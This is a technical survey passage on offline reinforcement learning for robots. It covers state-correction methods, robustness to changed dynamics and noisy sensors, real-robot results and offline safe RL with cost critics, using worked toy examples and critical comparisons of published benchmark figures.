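State correction is an attempt to give the policy a useful response once something has pushed it out of the data. The log contains no examples of a robot coming back from an unfamiliar posture, so the methods have to manufacture them. Four methods do this in almost the same way. Each takes a logged state *s* and adds a little random noise to it,

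$$\hat s=s+\beta\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

where β sets the size of the noise. Each then adjusts the policy so that its action in the noisy state ŝ leads to a next state that resembles the log.

A toy case makes it easy to check what each method teaches the policy. Suppose the state is a single number and the next state is the state plus the action. In one log entry, an action of 0.5 leads from 2.0 to 2.5. If noise shifts the starting state to 2.4, an action of 0.1 would still lead to 2.5, whereas repeating the logged action would lead to 2.9 and keep the whole error of 0.4. A method that teaches the policy to correct such errors should therefore make it choose 0.1 in state 2.4.

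### Aiming for the logged next state

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022) introduced the first of these methods, SDC, in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They did so partly because a robot rarely starts in exactly the same state as a logged run. The half-cheetah's state has 17 numbers, and each varies randomly by up to 0.1 in either direction at the start of a run. A log of a million steps contains only about 1,000 starts.

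SDC learns two models from the log. The dynamics model *M* predicts the next state from a state and an action. The transition model *U* predicts it from the state alone, so it describes where the behaviour policy usually goes next. The policy then maximises its Q-value subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{MMD}\big(M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s)),\,U(s)\big)\big]\le\eta,\qquad \eta=0.05.$$

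SDC uses the same distance measure and threshold as BEAR, but it compares the states that actions lead to, whereas BEAR compares the policy's actions with logged actions. In the toy case, *U* gives 2.5 for the original state 2.0, and *M* gives 2.4 plus the action for the noisy state. The two agree when the action is 0.1, so SDC does teach correction. However, its constraint applies only to the average over logged states, and SDC still needs CQL's penalty to limit the Q-values.

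Zhang and colleagues tested SDC on a two-by-two-unit map where an agent must get round an obstacle to reach a goal. Every logged run started at a height of 0.8 or below, and the test runs started between 0.8 and 0.9. Over five training runs, SDC did far better than CQL and BEAR, which followed the behaviour policy's usual moves and failed the task. SDC's performance depended heavily on the amount of noise. The policy also failed when there was too little, because it never practised on unfamiliar states, while too much noise left the logged next state too far from the noisy state to be a sensible target.

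### An inverse model with the old labels

A dynamics model can be hard to learn when the state is complicated, so Jiang and colleagues designed their method, out-of-sample state recovery (OSR), to work without one. OSR instead uses an inverse dynamics model *I*, which predicts the action that connects two consecutive states.

To train it, they add a noisy copy of every entry to the log. The copy has a noisy starting state but keeps the logged action and the logged next state. The policy then learns to match the inverse model's predictions by minimising

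$$\mathbb{E}_{(\tilde s,s')}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(I(\cdot\mid\tilde s,s')\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big)\Big],$$

where *s̃* is either a logged state or a noisy one. As in SDC, CQL's penalty handles the Q-values.

The toy case shows a problem with the labels. Moving from 2.4 to 2.5 takes an action of 0.1, but the noisy entry is still labeled 0.5. If this were the only entry, the inverse model would learn to predict 0.5, and the policy would learn to repeat the logged action and move from 2.4 to 2.9.

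A larger log makes the inverse model better but doesn't necessarily help the policy. If the logged actions vary a lot and the noise is small, most pairs of states that lie 0.1 apart really do come from actions near 0.1. The inverse model will then answer about 0.1 for the pair (2.4, 2.5). But the policy sees only the 2.4. It has to average the inverse model's answers over all the next states that accompany 2.4 in the enlarged log. If the inverse model fits that log perfectly, the average is

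$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\mid\tilde s}\big[I(a\mid\tilde s,s')\big]=p(a\mid\tilde s),$$

which is just the distribution of logged actions attached to that state. A policy that imitated the logged actions from noisy states, with no inverse model at all, would learn the same thing. So in the ideal case OSR teaches noise-tolerant imitation rather than correction. Real networks don't fit perfectly, and an imperfect inverse model might pull the policy some way towards 0.1, but that would be a by-product of how it generalises.

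Jiang and colleagues prove that matching the inverse model makes the policy's next states match the behaviour policy's. However, the theorem assumes an inverse model that is exact in the noisy state, which would output 0.1 in the toy case. It also assumes that a small shift in the starting state barely changes where the behaviour policy goes next. Where that is true, the usual action already leads back to roughly the usual place, so imitating it also corrects the shift. This may hold for some gaits, since a robot with a stable stride can recover from a small wobble just by continuing to walk.

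Their ablation results also suggest that most of OSR's advantage over CQL on the half-cheetah log that mixes expert and mediocre runs comes from imitation. Without any disturbance, CQL scored 62.4 on this log. Adding plain imitation of the logged actions raised the score to 85.7, and imitation from noisy states raised it to 91.8. OSR scored 94.7, or 92.3 when Jiang and colleagues removed the noise. On the other two robots, imitation from noisy states came within four points of OSR. But these runs hardly test recovery. A more telling comparison would be to knock over robots trained with each method and see whether OSR does better than noisy imitation.

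A variant called OSR-v changes the Q-values instead of the policy. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\tilde s,s')}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}Q(\tilde s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim I(\cdot\mid\tilde s,s')}Q(\tilde s,a)\Big],$$

which lowers the values of the policy's own actions and raises those of the inverse model's actions. In logged states this is equivalent to CQL's penalty. OSR-v therefore extends CQL's re-ranking of actions to states just outside the log, which no uniform reduction in a state's value could do. Its preferred actions come from the same inverse model, though, so the doubt about the labels carries over.

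*Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) presents an imitation learning method that avoids the outdated labels. It trains a robot policy that plans 20 actions at a time. During training, the method perturbs the robot's readings of its own body but requires only the last ten actions to match the demonstration, which leaves the first ten free for a corrective movement. The evidence so far comes from simulated tasks with low-dimensional observations.

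### Choosing which familiar states to return to

Coming back to the data is of limited use if the nearest logged states are bad ones. The log of a clumsy robot contains plenty of postures from which it was about to fall. Mao and colleagues built their method, SCAS, to favour logged next states with high values. The policy maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\alpha(V(s')-V(s))}\,\big\|M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))-s'\big\|^2\Big],$$

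with λ = 0.25 and α = 5. The squared error measures how far the predicted next state is from the logged one, and the exponential gives more weight to log entries in which the value went up. In the paper itself, equation 19 lacks the minus sign before the squared error. Taken literally, it would reward the policy for missing its target. This is evidently a slip, because the term replaces a log-likelihood, which gets larger as the error shrinks.

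Suppose the toy log also contains a step from 2.0 to 1.8. Moving to 2.5 raises the value by 0.2, and moving to 1.8 lowers it by 0.2, so the weights are *e*¹ ≈ 2.72 and *e*⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. These weights shift the policy's target from 2.15, the midpoint of the two next states, to about 2.42, which is close to the better one. A weakness of squared error is that it makes the policy aim at an average of logged states, and that average may not be in the log.

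The weighting seems to matter. On four maze tasks, SCAS did much worse with α = 0, which treats all logged next states alike, than with α = 5. Raising α to 10 lowered performance, probably because a few entries dominated the training.

SCAS also omits CQL's penalty. Its correction term also discourages unfamiliar actions, because an action that leads from one logged state to another is usually one the log supports. Mao and colleagues prove this for the noise-free version of the term. When they removed CQL's penalty from SDC and OSR, the Q-values of both methods diverged early in training, while SCAS's Q-values stayed close to its policy's actual returns.

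Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that all three earlier methods are too strict, because a policy can be safe without reaching the particular next state in the log. Two of the three had also worked on OSR. Their method, density-aware safety perception (DASP), only encourages the policy to reach states that the behaviour policy visited often:

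$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s),\ \hat s'}\big[\log d^{\beta}(\hat s')\big].$$

Here *d*^β(ŝ′) is the density of the next state under the behaviour policy. In the toy case, an action of 0.1 leads from 2.4 to 2.5, and an action of −0.4 leads from 2.4 to 2.0. Both 2.5 and 2.0 are logged states, so DASP allows either action, and the Q-value determines which one the policy takes. The practical version also clips the density term, because the aim is to reach states with enough data rather than the most common one.

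Jiang, Jiang and Tan criticise SCAS and OSR for relying on separately trained models of the environment. DASP is tidier because it uses a single network to predict the next state and estimate its density, but it still depends on that prediction. Its printed formula seems to have a sign error, since the bonus increases with a loss that should be lower for familiar outcomes. The code probably has the correct sign, because in a check on the half-cheetah, a competent policy's actions got an average safety score of 0.64 and random actions got 0.38.

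### What happens after a knock

State correction clearly helps in the tests where CQL lost between a third and a half of its score. The table shows results after the strongest disturbance, 20 random actions, for policies that Jiang and colleagues trained on the mixed expert and mediocre logs. Each figure is an average over four training runs, with the drop from the undisturbed score in brackets.

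| Robot | SDC | OSR | OSR-v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 83.3 (−17.8%) | 91.7 (−3.2%) | 79.8 (−19.5%) |
| Walker | 95.6 (−9.2%) | 110.1 (−3.7%) | 106.7 (−5.5%) |
| Hopper | 89.2 (−20.9%) | 106.1 (−6.2%) | 105.6 (−6.7%) |

OSR's score fell the least on every robot. An appendix to the same paper swaps OSR's walker and hopper scores, so one set of labels must be wrong, but both drops are small. After only five random actions, none of the three methods' scores fell by more than 2.5%.

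OSR's success is surprising if it mostly teaches imitation. The disturbance may have left the robots in postures from which ordinary walking torques were good enough, and CQL's policy may have failed because it didn't produce them there. These tests may require only that a policy keep acting as usual when its state is slightly off.

The runs that started in generated unfamiliar states are harder to explain this way, because those states did not come from adding small noise to logged ones. OSR recovered in 69.9% of runs with the half-cheetah and 88.8% with the hopper, roughly twice CQL's rates, but in only 32.4% with the walker. Even on the half-cheetah, its average score was 40.1, less than half its score from a normal start.

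DASP's results come only from training on logs of mediocre controllers, where its main rival was OSR-10, a version of OSR with ten Q-networks. DASP scored higher in seven of the nine tests, but its undisturbed scores were also higher, so this doesn't show that it is more robust. In the percentages Jiang, Jiang and Tan report, DASP's score fell less than OSR-10's in just two of the nine tests. Those percentages don't match DASP's undisturbed scores, and if they are recomputed from those scores, DASP's fell less in only one test. With the half-cheetah and the strongest disturbance, for instance, DASP's score fell from 70.4 to 54.6, a drop of 22.4% rather than the reported 20.5%. OSR-10's fell by 24.3%.

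That last figure is also much worse than the 3.2% that OSR lost on the mixed log. The comparison is rough because the two versions differ, but state correction may protect a robot less when its log contains no expert runs to return to.

When Mao and colleagues added noise to the policies' actions, SCAS scored higher than TD3+BC, CQL and SDC at every noise level, and its score fell less as the noise increased. They did not include OSR in this comparison.

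They also tested a large gap in the data by deleting every log entry that touched one corner of a simple maze, about a quarter of its area, and starting the runs there. SCAS took 22.8 steps on average to leave the corner, and IQL took 37.7. SCAS also scored 572 to IQL's 335, with far less variation between training runs. This gap is much larger than the small noise that SCAS trains on. However, the goal lay just outside the deleted corner, so heading for the goal was nearly the same as returning to the data. IQL also left the corner, even though it has no correction term.

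### Scores that shrank in a rerun

OSR's numbers warrant caution. Jiang and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both report results on the same six AntMaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. The table gives the totals.

| Method | In the OSR paper (datasets labelled v0) | In the SCAS paper (datasets labelled v2) |
|---|---|---|
| OSR | 385.7 | 185.2 |
| SDC | 367.3 | 289.2 |
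| CQL | 303.6 | 218.0 |
| IQL | 378.0 | 392.4 |

OSR's total halved, and its score in each of the two largest mazes fell from 37.9 to zero. The dataset versions differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because IQL's total hardly changed. CQL also did worse in the second set, which may account for part of the drop in OSR and SDC, since both are built on CQL. Mao and colleagues ran OSR's official code and tuned it for each dataset as the original paper specifies. Both they and the people who published the higher figures had competing methods to promote.

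The gap also appears outside mazes. On the mixed half-cheetah log, OSR scored 94.7 in its own paper and 63.7 in the rerun, even though both papers label the data v2 here. The small drops in performance after a knock were measured on the higher-scoring policies, and nobody has shown that the rerun's policies would hold up as well.

This confusion also affects later comparisons. Jiang, Jiang and Tan list OSR's original v0 maze scores, under the name OSR-10, next to v2 scores for SDC and SCAS, so readers can't use their table to determine which method navigates best.

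### How far from the data correction can reach

The noise in these methods is tiny. SCAS first rescales most datasets so that each number in the state has a standard deviation of 1, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. If the walker's lean varies in the log with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, typical noise tilts the torso by 0.0003 radians, or about 0.02 degrees. A robot leaning at 50 degrees is more than 2,000 times that far from its usual posture. Any useful response to such a lean comes from extrapolation, as it would for a policy trained with CQL.

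Increasing the noise can hurt performance. When Jiang and colleagues raised it from 0.001 to 0.01, OSR's score on the hopper fell from 112.9 to 17.1. This would be expected if the policy imitates logged actions, since the right torque for one posture is wrong for a more distant one. SCAS tolerated noise of 0.01 on the maze tasks but did badly at 1.

Another reason for SDC, SCAS and DASP to stay close to the log is that their predictions of the next state also come from a network trained on it. Suppose the floor in the toy case is slippery around 2.4, so that an action of 0.1 leads to 2.7. If no log entry starts near there, the model may still predict 2.5. Training will then score the action as a perfect correction, even though the robot can't perform it. Zhang and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both limit this risk by predicting only one step ahead, so that errors don't accumulate over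 several steps. In tests with dynamics models at different stages of training, SCAS's performance rose as the model became more accurate and then levelled off. But accuracy on logged transitions is weak evidence of accuracy far from them.

Predicting a single step has its own drawback, because the walker's time step lasts 0.008 seconds and no torque can bring a badly tilted torso upright in that time. A stumbling robot may first have to throw a leg far out to the side, into a posture at least as unfamiliar as its current one. An objective that rewards only the immediate return to familiar states would discourage that movement. The Q-value could in principle favour the longer route, but there is no data from those unfamiliar states to train it on either.

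Sometimes the log contains no route back to familiar states, as when OSR could not return the walker to them after 100 random actions. Jiang and colleagues expect OSR and SDC to work when the unfamiliar state is no farther from familiar ones than about the size of the training noise.

Returning to familiar states can also be wrong. If someone has parked a car across the route that a delivery robot's log covers, the familiar states are on the far side of the car, and a policy that strongly prefers them could drive the robot into it. SCAS's value weights would not prevent this, because they come from the same log, in which the route was clear. The careful action is to stop, even though stopping may be rare in the data.

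None of the four methods adds a way to stop or ask for help. They change which torques the walker's policy outputs, but those torques still can't be used to tell whether the robot is returning to familiar states or falling. DASP comes closest to having a warning signal, since its density model could in principle run alongside the policy and flag rarely visited states, but Jiang, Jiang and Tan use the model only to train the policy.

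## Changed dynamics, noisy observations and transfer to real machines

In the tests so far, a disturbance could change the robot's posture, but its weight, motors and sensors stayed as they were in the logged data. Real machines wear out, carry loads and lose their calibration. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022) note that a real robot may differ from its training environment in mass, friction, sensor noise and the delay before an action takes effect, and that current policies can fail dramatically after even mild changes.

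### What becomes unfamiliar

Altered dynamics are the hardest change to notice. In the toy case used for state correction, a logged action of 0.5 moves the robot from 2.0 to 2.5. If the robot now carries a load, the same action might only take it to 2.3. The log contains both the state and the action, so only the result is new, and the Q-value still describes the unloaded robot. The robot may reach unfamiliar states later, as the shortfalls add up.

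A delay has a similar effect. If torques take 0.024 seconds to reach the walker's motors, each one arrives three time steps late, when the walker is no longer in the posture the policy chose it for.

A faulty sensor leaves the robot's body unchanged but gives the policy the wrong state. Suppose the robot's true state is 2.0 and the sensor reads 2.4. If the log has nothing near 2.4, the policy extrapolates even though the robot is in a familiar posture. If the log contains states near 2.4, the policy outputs a well-trained action for a posture the robot isn't in, and checking the reading alone would not catch the error.

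A policy that moves from a simulator to a real machine can encounter changed dynamics and noisy observations at once, because the simulator only approximates the machine's masses, delays and sensor errors.

Pessimism doesn't directly address changed dynamics, noisy observations or transfer to real machines. It lowers value estimates where the logged data is sparse, but a robot heavier than the one that produced the data can go wrong even in states the data covers well.

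### Smoothing against noisy readings

In *RORL*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) first attacked a CQL policy for the walker. They rescaled the state numbers to a standard deviation of 1, then shifted each number the policy received by up to ε, searching for the shift that changed its action the most. Even tiny shifts clearly lowered the score, and the Q-values changed sharply between neighbouring states.

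RORL adds three terms to the training of a policy and ten Q-networks. All three terms use states *ŝ* from a small box around each logged state *s*.

One term smooths the Q-values by penalising the worst gap δ = Q(*ŝ*, *a*) − Q(*s*, *a*) found in the box, where *a* is the logged action. The penalty is 0.8δ² if the value at *ŝ* is higher and 0.2δ² if it is lower, because overestimates do more harm in offline learning. A value 10 points too high therefore gets a penalty of 80, and one 10 points too low gets a penalty of 20. Another term smooths the policy by keeping its actions at *ŝ* close to its actions at *s*.

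Smoothing can also spread high values from logged states to unlogged neighbours. The remaining term counteracts this by training each Q-network towards

$$Q_i(\hat s,\hat a)-\lambda\,u(\hat s,\hat a),$$

where *â* is the policy's own action at *ŝ* and *u* is the standard deviation of the ten networks' estimates. If the standard deviation is 8 and λ is 1, the target is 8 points below the current estimate.

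The table shows results for walker policies trained on a mediocre controller's log. Each score is an average over attack strengths from 0 to 0.3. EDAC is a version of SAC-N that trains its Q-networks to differ from one another. The middle column shows RORL with the uncertainty penalty applied only at logged states.

| Attack on the readings | RORL | RORL, penalty at logged states only | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|
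| Random noise | 94.1 | 74.1 | 95.1 |
| Largest change in action | 91.0 | 70.5 | 68.3 |
| Largest change in action, stronger search | 56.9 | 44.1 | 37.2 |
| Lowest-valued action | 71.0 | 46.3 | 62.1 |
| Lowest-valued action, stronger search | 43.3 | 26.9 | 35.9 |
| Average | 71.2 | 52.4 | 59.7 |

Extending the penalty to unlogged states raised the average score by almost 19 points, which is good evidence that training on states just outside the log matters. Without that extension, RORL did worse than EDAC overall. Smoothing also did little for IQL, with slight gains on the walker and hopper and almost none on the half-cheetah.

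Random noise hardly hurt either RORL or EDAC. Ordinary sensor noise is probably closer to random noise than to the other attacks, which require access to the policy and in some cases to its Q-values. But a miscalibrated sensor makes the same error at every step, and none of the five attacks simulates that.

Yang and colleagues used small training boxes for these experiments, of at most 0.07. If the walker's lean has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, as in the earlier example, a box of 0.07 corresponds to about 0.4 degrees, while the strongest attack shifts the reading by 1.7 degrees. RORL's theoretical guarantee for environments with linear structure concerns performance without any attack.

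RORL's smoothing also conflicts with state correction. In the toy case, the logged action at 2.0 is 0.5, and the policy now reads 2.4. RORL's policy term pulls the action towards 0.5, while SDC pulls it towards 0.1. If the sensor is wrong, 0.5 is the better action, but if something pushed the robot to 2.4, 0.1 is better. A single reading isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. This conflict can't be the full explanation for RORL's heavy losses after 20 random actions in Jiang and colleagues' test, because OSR did well in that test and its training labels also repeat the logged action.

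### Planning for the worst transition model

Robust reinforcement learning deals with altered dynamics by preparing for a whole set of possible environments. Panaganti and colleagues start from the environment that produced the log, which they call the nominal model *P*ᵒ. For each state and action, their set contains every distribution of next states within a distance ρ of the nominal one:

$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\{P:\ D(P,P^o_{s,a})\le\rho\}.$$

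The distance *D* is total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The ordinary Q-learning target then becomes a worst case over the set:

$$(TQ)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\inf_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\Big[\max_b Q(s',b)\Big].$$

Suppose a steady action always leads to a state worth 80, while a risky one leads to a state worth 200 with probability 0.2 and to one worth 60 otherwise. The risky action is worth 88 on average, so ordinary Q-learning ranks it higher. Now let ρ be 0.2 and suppose there is a failure state worth 0, such as lying on the floor. The worst case moves a fifth of the probability from the best outcomes to that state. The steady action is then worth 0.8 × 80 = 64 and the risky one 0.8 × 60 = 48, so the robust update ranks the steady action higher, which is a recognisable form of caution.

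An offline learner only has data from the nominal model. Panaganti and colleagues get round this by rewriting the worst case as

$$\sup_{\eta}\Big\{(1-\rho)\,\eta-\mathbb E_{s'\sim P^o_{s,a}}\Big[\big(\eta-\max_b Q(s',b)\big)_+\Big]\Big\},$$

where (*x*)₊ is *x* if positive and 0 otherwise. The average now runs over logged transitions alone. Their algorithm, robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), trains an extra network to supply the best η for each state and action. For the steady action above, η = 80 gives 64 again.

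RFQI provably comes close to the best possible worst-case performance, but the proof assumes that the log covers everything any policy could reach in the nominal environment. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply when a policy can reach states in that environment that are missing from the log.

Panaganti and colleagues implemented RFQI on top of BCQ and compared it with a non-robust version, which is essentially a behaviour-constrained method of the BCQ type, so their experiments also show how such a method performs under altered physics. When they changed the damping of the hopper's joints by 30%, RFQI scored about 3,000, almost as much as in the unaltered simulator, while the non-robust policy scored about 1,400. With much stiffer foot joints, RFQI scored 3,200 and the non-robust policy 1,400. On the half-cheetah, when joint stiffness changed by more than 50%, RFQI scored about 5,500 and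 the non-robust policy 4,300.

The two methods performed about equally under other changes, which were to the hopper's motor range or thigh stiffness and the half-cheetah's damping or friction. Panaganti and colleagues suspect that the logs were not representative for those parameters. An operator would struggle to predict which changes the policy can tolerate.

The theory also fits these robots poorly. The simulators are deterministic, so a robot with stiffer joints always lands in a slightly different posture from the original. The total variation distance between the two outcomes is then 1, the maximum, however small the difference in posture. With ρ = 0.5, the value Panaganti and colleagues chose for the hopper, the set therefore excludes the stiffer robot but includes an environment that randomly alters 40% of actions. They tested that change on a cart balancing a pole, where RFQI earned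 75% more reward than its non-robust counterpart. Mao and colleagues' tests of SCAS with noisy actions were closer to this kind of change than to a heavier robot.

With only one possible next state, the worst case is simply 1 − ρ times that state's value, and the robust update becomes

$$r(s,a)+\gamma(1-\rho)\max_b Q(s',b).$$

This is ordinary Q-learning with a smaller discount factor. At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5 the factor is 0.495, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for less than 0.1% of its full value. A shorter horizon does not obviously make a policy more careful, since a fall later in the run counts for less. The trained networks only approximate this update, and the approximation may account for some of the benefit. But the preference for steady outcomes in the example above depended on randomness that these robots don't have.

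### Robustness to gaps in the data

Some methods called robust guard against something else, the learner's ignorance of the original environment. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, define their set of models by

$$\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}=\Big\{\hat T:\ \mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat T_{\mathrm{MLE}}(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)^2\big]\le\xi\Big\},$$

where T̂_MLE is the model that best fits the log. Because the average covers only logged states and actions, a model in this set has to agree closely with the log but can predict anything elsewhere. RFQI's set allows some change everywhere, including in familiar states. If ξ is small, RAMBO's set excludes a heavier robot, because that robot would behave differently in the logged states too.

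RAMBO trains the policy and the model against each other. The policy learns to raise its value in simulated runs, and the model learns to minimise

$$\lambda V^{\pi}_{\hat T}-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\log\hat T(s',r\mid s,a)\big].$$

The second term keeps the model accurate on the log. Outside the log, only the first term matters, and it makes the simulated world as unfavourable as possible. The simulated runs start from logged states and last two or five steps, at most 0.04 seconds for the walker, so they stay close to the data, as CSVE's do.

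RAMBO scored a total of 826 over 12 locomotion logs, compared with 694 without the adversarial training and 767 for CQL. On six AntMaze tasks it totalled 67, against 378 for IQL. Rigter and colleagues suggest this may be because methods trained on simulated runs are too aggressive and hit the walls. If so, a method designed to be pessimistic about unfamiliar states produced policies that hit walls. These benchmarks all used the original physics, so they don't show how RAMBO performs on a changed robot.

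Chenreddy and Delage put the uncertainty set around the Q-values instead. Their 2026 method, ERSAC, replaces the lowest-estimate rule of SAC-N with

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{q\in\mathcal U(s')}\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[q(a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\big],$$

where 𝒰(*s′*) is a set of plausible value lists, each giving one value per action. Suppose one network values two actions at 10 and 4, another values them at 4 and 10, and the policy takes each action half the time. SAC-N assumes the worst for each action separately and arrives at 4. Neither network thinks both actions are bad, however. A set that contains only the two lists and the mixtures between them gives 7, because every list in it averages 7.

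The difference matters most when data are scarce. With 1,000 logged steps of a simulated moon lander, SAC-N scored 69 and a version of ERSAC with an ellipsoidal set scored 97, where 100 is a reference policy's score. With 100,000 steps, the scores were 98 and 104. In these experiments, Chenreddy and Delage varied the size of the log and how risk-seeking the behaviour policy was, but not the dynamics. ERSAC's training losses also use only logged states.

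### Offline policies on real robots

Levine and colleagues see the popularity of simulator training as a sign of weakness in offline learning. If engineers could reliably train a policy on existing data, they would have less need to build an accurate simulator and then transfer the policy to a real machine.

Training on records from the machine itself avoids much of the mismatch. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) provides logs of two tasks on a dexterous manipulation platform and a way to run the learned policies on the real system. Controllers trained in simulation collected the data. When such a controller runs on the hardware, the log records the actual effects of its actions, even if the simulator would have predicted different ones.

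*Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 800 hours of work with a robot arm. The arm learned to reach for a position and to slide, lift and place a heavy glass lid. The training data were about 3,000 runs of a hand-written controller, most of them successful. The paper compares imitation with IQL, AWAC and a version of MOReL with an added imitation term, using 12 test runs per policy.

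To test the effect of a gap in the data, the researchers deleted every sliding run in which the lid started in the centre of the table, then started the lid there in the test runs. Each run's score is the highest reward it reaches, which is at most 1 for this task.

| Method | Centre start, full log | Centre start, those runs deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.791 | 0.764 |
| MOReL | 0.776 | 0.793 |
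| AWAC | 0.813 | 0.830 |
| IQL | 0.811 | 0.811 |

The offline methods did no worse with the gap, and imitation lost about 3%. This is encouraging, but the gap was easy because the policies had data from both sides of it and could interpolate. A lid that started on one side may also have passed through the centre on its way to the goal.

The offline methods also followed a moving goal better than the imitation policy did. Zhou and colleagues trained the policies with fixed goals, then moved the goal along circles, squares and digits. The imitation policy seemed to get stuck and didn't complete the circle, the square or the 8, while the others largely traced the whole curve. A robot that halts when the task changes scores badly on this measure, although halting may sometimes be the cautious response.

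The clearest evidence about caution comes from another comparison, in which Zhou and colleagues tested each policy on the same task as in its training data. Some policies output the joint positions the arm should move to, and others output only a change from the current positions. Of the 24 combinations of offline method, task and input format that used absolute positions, six led to violent crashes, though training had not converged in one of the six. None of the 24 combinations that used position changes led to violent crashes, and neither did any of the 16 imitation policies.

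Absolute positions are riskier because an extrapolated output can be a target far from the arm's current position. Zhou and colleagues describe the other format as equivalent to restricting the policy to a small region around its current state. Conservative training didn't prevent the crashes, but changing the output format apparently did. An engineer can limit each movement this way without knowing which states are unfamiliar. The limit won't make the movements correct, though, and it would help a walking robot less, since the robot may need a fast step to avoid falling.

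These are reward scores, so they can't be converted into success rates. Kumar and Singh reported a success rate for the closed drawer, but from only eight trials.

### Tolerance without a warning

A robust policy can be more careful than an ordinary one within the range of changes it was designed for. RFQI's rewards fell more gradually as the hopper's physics moved away from the original, which gives an operator more time to notice a problem. But someone has to choose the range beforehand. Panaganti and colleagues set its size, ρ, by trying values from 0.2 to 0.6, and these values don't correspond to any particular number of extra kilograms.

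Setting the range to its widest, ρ = 1, doesn't produce a policy that stops in unfamiliar states. The worst case then sends every action to the failure state, whatever the log contains. This removes all future value from the update, so the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. For the walker, whose reward includes forward speed, that could mean lunging forward.

Outside the chosen range, the policy still outputs torques in the usual format. RORL's smoothing may even make problems harder to detect, since it trains the policy to change its actions less when its readings change. Disagreement among the ten Q-networks could serve as a warning, but the policy runs without them after training. It would also be a poor indicator of altered dynamics, because the networks may agree perfectly about a familiar action in a familiar state even though the action now has a different result.

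A learned dynamics model could help detect that case. In the toy example, it would predict 2.5, but the loaded robot would arrive at 2.3. The error could be detected after one step, but responding to it requires a system that compares predictions with outcomes while the robot is running and can switch to a fallback controller, as PROOF does for legged robots.

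## Broken safety limits in offline safe reinforcement learning

With the methods covered so far, a policy avoids harm only if the harm lowers its reward. One number has to express both how fast the walker should go and how much a fall matters. Offline *safe* reinforcement learning separates the two. Every logged step has a reward and also a *cost*, typically 1 if the robot breaks a safety rule, such as a speed limit, and 0 otherwise. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

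$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C(\tau)]\le\kappa,$$

where *R*(τ) and *C*(τ) are the total reward and total cost of a run τ, and κ is the budget.

This builds a limited kind of caution into the problem. The budget limits only the harms included in the cost, and only on average. A policy that breaks no rules in 19 runs and breaks them 200 times in the twentieth has an average cost of 10, which satisfies a budget of 10. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, call this a soft constraint and consider it unacceptable where safety is critical.

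### Why pessimism has to change sign

Most of these methods train a *cost critic*, Q_c(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total future cost of taking an action and following the policy afterwards. It learns the same way as the reward critic, from the target *c* + γQ_c(*s′*, *a′*).

A pessimistic estimate should be low for rewards but high for costs, because underestimating a cost makes a dangerous action look permitted. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) therefore adjusts costs upwards and rewards downwards for unsafe or unfamiliar actions. In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) train two reward critics and use the lower estimate, but do not do this for costs because it would tend to underestimate them. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several cost critics and uses their mean plus a multiple of their standard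 deviation.

The size of an estimation error also matters more for cost than for reward. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) point out in *COptiDICE* that a reward estimate can be useful as long as it ranks the actions correctly, whereas a cost estimate is compared with a fixed budget. Many methods do this by maximising reward minus λ times the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget. Training raises λ while the estimated cost is over budget and lowers it otherwise. Suppose the budget is 10 and a policy's true cost is 12, but the critic's estimate is 9. Then λ falls towards zero, and training maximises reward with almost no penalty for cost.

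### An unsafe action that slips under the budget

The change of sign doesn't extend the training to new states. Xu and colleagues train the cost critic in their method, constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q_c(s,a)-y_c)^2\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\ a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

where *y*_c is the usual target and ν produces unfamiliar actions. To find such actions, they sample from the current policy and keep those that a separate network, trained on the log, flags as unusual. The second term raises the estimated cost of these actions, and α stops growing once that cost exceeds 1.5 times the budget. But both averages use states from the log 𝒟, exactly as in CQL.

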